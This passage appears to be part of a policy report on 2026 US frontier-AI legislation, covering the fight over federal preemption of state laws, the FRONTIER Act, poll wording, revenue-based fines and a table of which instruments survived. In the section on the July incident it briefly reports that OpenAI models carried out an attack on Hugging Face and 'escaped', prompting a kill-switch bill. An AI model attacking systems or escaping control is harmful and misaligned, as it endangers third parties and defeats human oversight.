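House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft on the day it appeared. Its *STATEMENT* (2026) said the proposal "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said it was not speaking for the party leadership. He also said the commission would have its own plan ready for when Democrats controlled the House the next year.

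The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption clause. In a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO and other unions asked for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling". The heads of the main teachers' and flight attendants' unions responded "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

Safety groups had wanted federal duties, but they objected to preempting state laws in exchange. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that it still did not justify overriding the states (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year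 preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Republicans disagreed about preemption. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported it but planned to look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. More than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed it in a letter led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*.

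Trade associations were more favorable, but most of their praise was for a national standard in general. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents 80 companies, including frontier laboratories, chipmakers and cloud providers. Its chief executive wants a national standard that preempts state law, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*. A week after the draft appeared, Mike Flynn asked senators on ITI's behalf to put CAISI into law and increase its funding, which the draft would also have done (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). Cybersecurity Dive reports that ITI praised another part of the draft, the renewal of a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats.

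ITI favored preemption and several of the draft's less contentious parts, but that does not mean it endorsed compulsory audits or fines of up to $1 million a day.

Other groups made the same distinction more openly. NetChoice, whose members include large internet companies, applauded the sponsors for creating a federal standard, but its policy director warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. The software association BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive", and TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed it as a way to advance the conversation. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado (2026) went further in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, supporting licensed auditors as part of the draft's basic design while asking for changes to the details.

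The White House wanted the House draft bill's preemption but not the duties attached to it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. As a result, no large group supported the whole draft.

### The July incident and the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack, House members introduced two bipartisan bills. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked one of them, the Lieu and Moran bill on shutting models down, to the incident. Only weeks earlier, CSIS had found that support for a compulsory kill switch had fallen since SB 1047.

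The other was the FRONTIER Act. The incident can't have prompted most of the bill, because the text grew out of the June draft and Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) is dated July 21. But the incident gave the sponsors a new argument. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

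In their July bill, Trahan and Obernolte also narrowed which state laws would be displaced, from all those on AI development to those on transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risk. This is close to Bullock's one-to-one exchange. Obernolte kept a single national standard, and Trahan got a provision for suspending models in an emergency, which the June draft lacked.

Some critics came to support the new terms. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, said the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" should inspire confidence. Scott Peters, a sponsor who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the text. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who also sponsored the bill, called it imperfect but wanted something that could pass "this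 Congress".

The bill remained in committee. In August, the Fortune op-ed *Congress Needs an AI Framework Now* (2026) warned that the fight over preemption could block legislation the country needed for other reasons. By September, preemption was a campaign issue. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) compared it to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many American workers blame for lost factory jobs.

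### Why the price changed after November

Democrats won the November midterms and will take control of Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note. Within a month of the election, members of Congress had put forward the three bills described at the start: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

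The election improved Democrats' bargaining position. In June, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a hearing for any federal duty. By December she could expect a friendlier committee within weeks, so she had less reason to offer preemption in return for Republican support.

Rejecting the bargain had also become a worse option for the companies. In June, they could reject it and expect little federal regulation. Over the following months, the administration restricted access to Anthropic's models, staggered an OpenAI release and obtained the White House accord on auditors. Developers were now under federal pressure and still did not have preemption.

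Preemption had proved unpopular in both parties. Its supporters had lost a Senate vote and failed to get it into a defense bill, and then could not unite either party behind the June draft. A sponsor who included preemption in a bill risked losing more votes than they gained.

The concessions needed to pass federal preemption of state AI laws could grow again. The three new bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, and the administration has wanted preemption since 2025. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Trahan is still trying to win Obernolte's support for her revised bill. Companies also have a growing reason to ask for preemption, because states are considering stricter laws, such as California's AB 1.

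### How the companies and the White House moved

OpenAI's position has changed the most. The company opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, then published a federal blueprint on June 2, 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint's approach as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states. OpenAI thus accepted duties it had once resisted, on condition that the states could not add to them. In August, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Early in December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of the future, again supporting a principle rather than any of the three bills.

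Anthropic has supported legislation more consistently, but the rules it prefers have also become stricter. In 2025 it proposed a transparency framework. CSIS compared nine frameworks, ranked Anthropic's among the two lightest and found it was the only one without security measures. By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for independent evaluation, penalties that rise with revenue and a government power to block releases. Its draft bill that October made the blocking power hard to use and limited what states could do, which led critics to question how strict the company would be when it wrote the details itself.

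The other large developers have taken fewer recorded positions on specific proposals. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but signing a voluntary pledge is weak evidence that a company would support the same duty in law.

The White House at first saw regulation as an obstacle, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". After Mythos, economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of requiring models to be "proven safe" before release, and Bullock writes that officials considered FDA-style licensing. But the order Trump signed in June made testing voluntary. The administration has since acted against individual models but has avoided creating a general legal duty.

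### What polls can show

Polls on SB 1047 gave opposite results depending on who wrote the question. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, described the bill to California voters as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It found support of 59 percent in July 2024 and 70 percent in late August, with margins of error of about five points.

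The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told its poll respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars, and might lead companies to leave the state. In that poll, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. Both questions presented only one side's case, and the Chamber's was also misleading about start-ups, since few could afford a model that cost $100 million to train.

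Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults a more neutral question in April and May 2025. Respondents chose whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules. This is good evidence that most Americans wanted some regulation, but the question did not mention licenses, audits or preemption.

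Hashim and colleagues also point to a December 2026 poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Wanting a slowdown doesn't imply a view on whether an outside auditor or a federal agency should test models. None of these poll questions covered how large a fine should be or whether it should depend on revenue.

### The missing debate over revenue-based fines

Apart from Anthropic's proposal in June 2026, Americans have hardly debated revenue-based fines. Arguments about company revenue have mostly been about which developers a law should cover. In July, for example, Representative Scott Franklin of Florida praised the FRONTIER Act for tying its duties to AI spending and sparing small companies, but did not mention the size of the fines.

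Even fixed fines got little attention. When the Assembly committee considered SB 53 in July 2025, two months before the bill passed, the penalty amount was still blank. More than 100 organizations complained in their letter against the June 2026 draft that it would not keep dangerous products off the market, but they did not discuss the level of its fines. New York's negotiators did argue over the size of penalties, but in dollar amounts rather than percentages of revenue.

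SB 1047 came closest to a scaled penalty, with fines based on a percentage of training cost. Both houses of California's legislature passed it, so at least one American legislature has accepted that a fine should grow with the size of the project. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objections concerned other parts of it, and he wrote in his veto message that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

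Politicians have discussed much larger claims on the companies' money than a maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in major AI firms, and Trump said he would talk to the companies about government stakes.

One reason for the silence on revenue-based penalties is that preemption took up most of the argument. Another is that the June draft borrowed from SB 53, which had fixed fines. Bullock found that parts of the draft's transparency section came almost word for word from that bill. Trump's attacks on European fines against American technology companies probably also make Europe's percentage-of-revenue formula unattractive to Republicans. The lack of organized opposition is therefore weak evidence of whether such a penalty could pass, because no prominent American bill has yet included one for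 trade associations to oppose.

### Results by instrument

The table shows the main supporters and opponents of each instrument and the version that remained as of December 2026. Some supporters backed an instrument only in a particular form.

| Instrument | Supporters | Opponents | Version that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own review, with a published framework | Newsom, Wiener, Anthropic; OpenAI from 2026 | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress; OpenAI in 2025 | Law in California, New York and Illinois |
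| Government testing before release | Hawley, Blumenthal, Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer; OpenAI, without a power to block | The White House, if compulsory | Voluntary testing by federal agencies |
| License or approval before release | OpenAI in 2023; Schiff in 2026 | The White House, as a general legal duty | None in law; MONITOR Act proposed |
| Independent evaluation | Bauer-Kahan, Trahan, AVERI, Alliance for Secure AI, Center for Data Innovation | NetChoice, on the June 2026 draft | Compulsory audits in Illinois; disclosure only in California and New York |
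| Power to stop a model | Trahan, Lieu, Moran; Anthropic, through a court | Opponents of SB 1047's shutdown duty | No dedicated federal or state law; the government has used export controls |
| Fixed fines | Sponsors of the state laws and the FRONTIER Act | Hochul, at the level New York legislators first passed | Up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |
| Revenue-based fines | Anthropic, without a percentage | No organized campaign | None in American frontier law; up to 3 percent of turnover in the EU |
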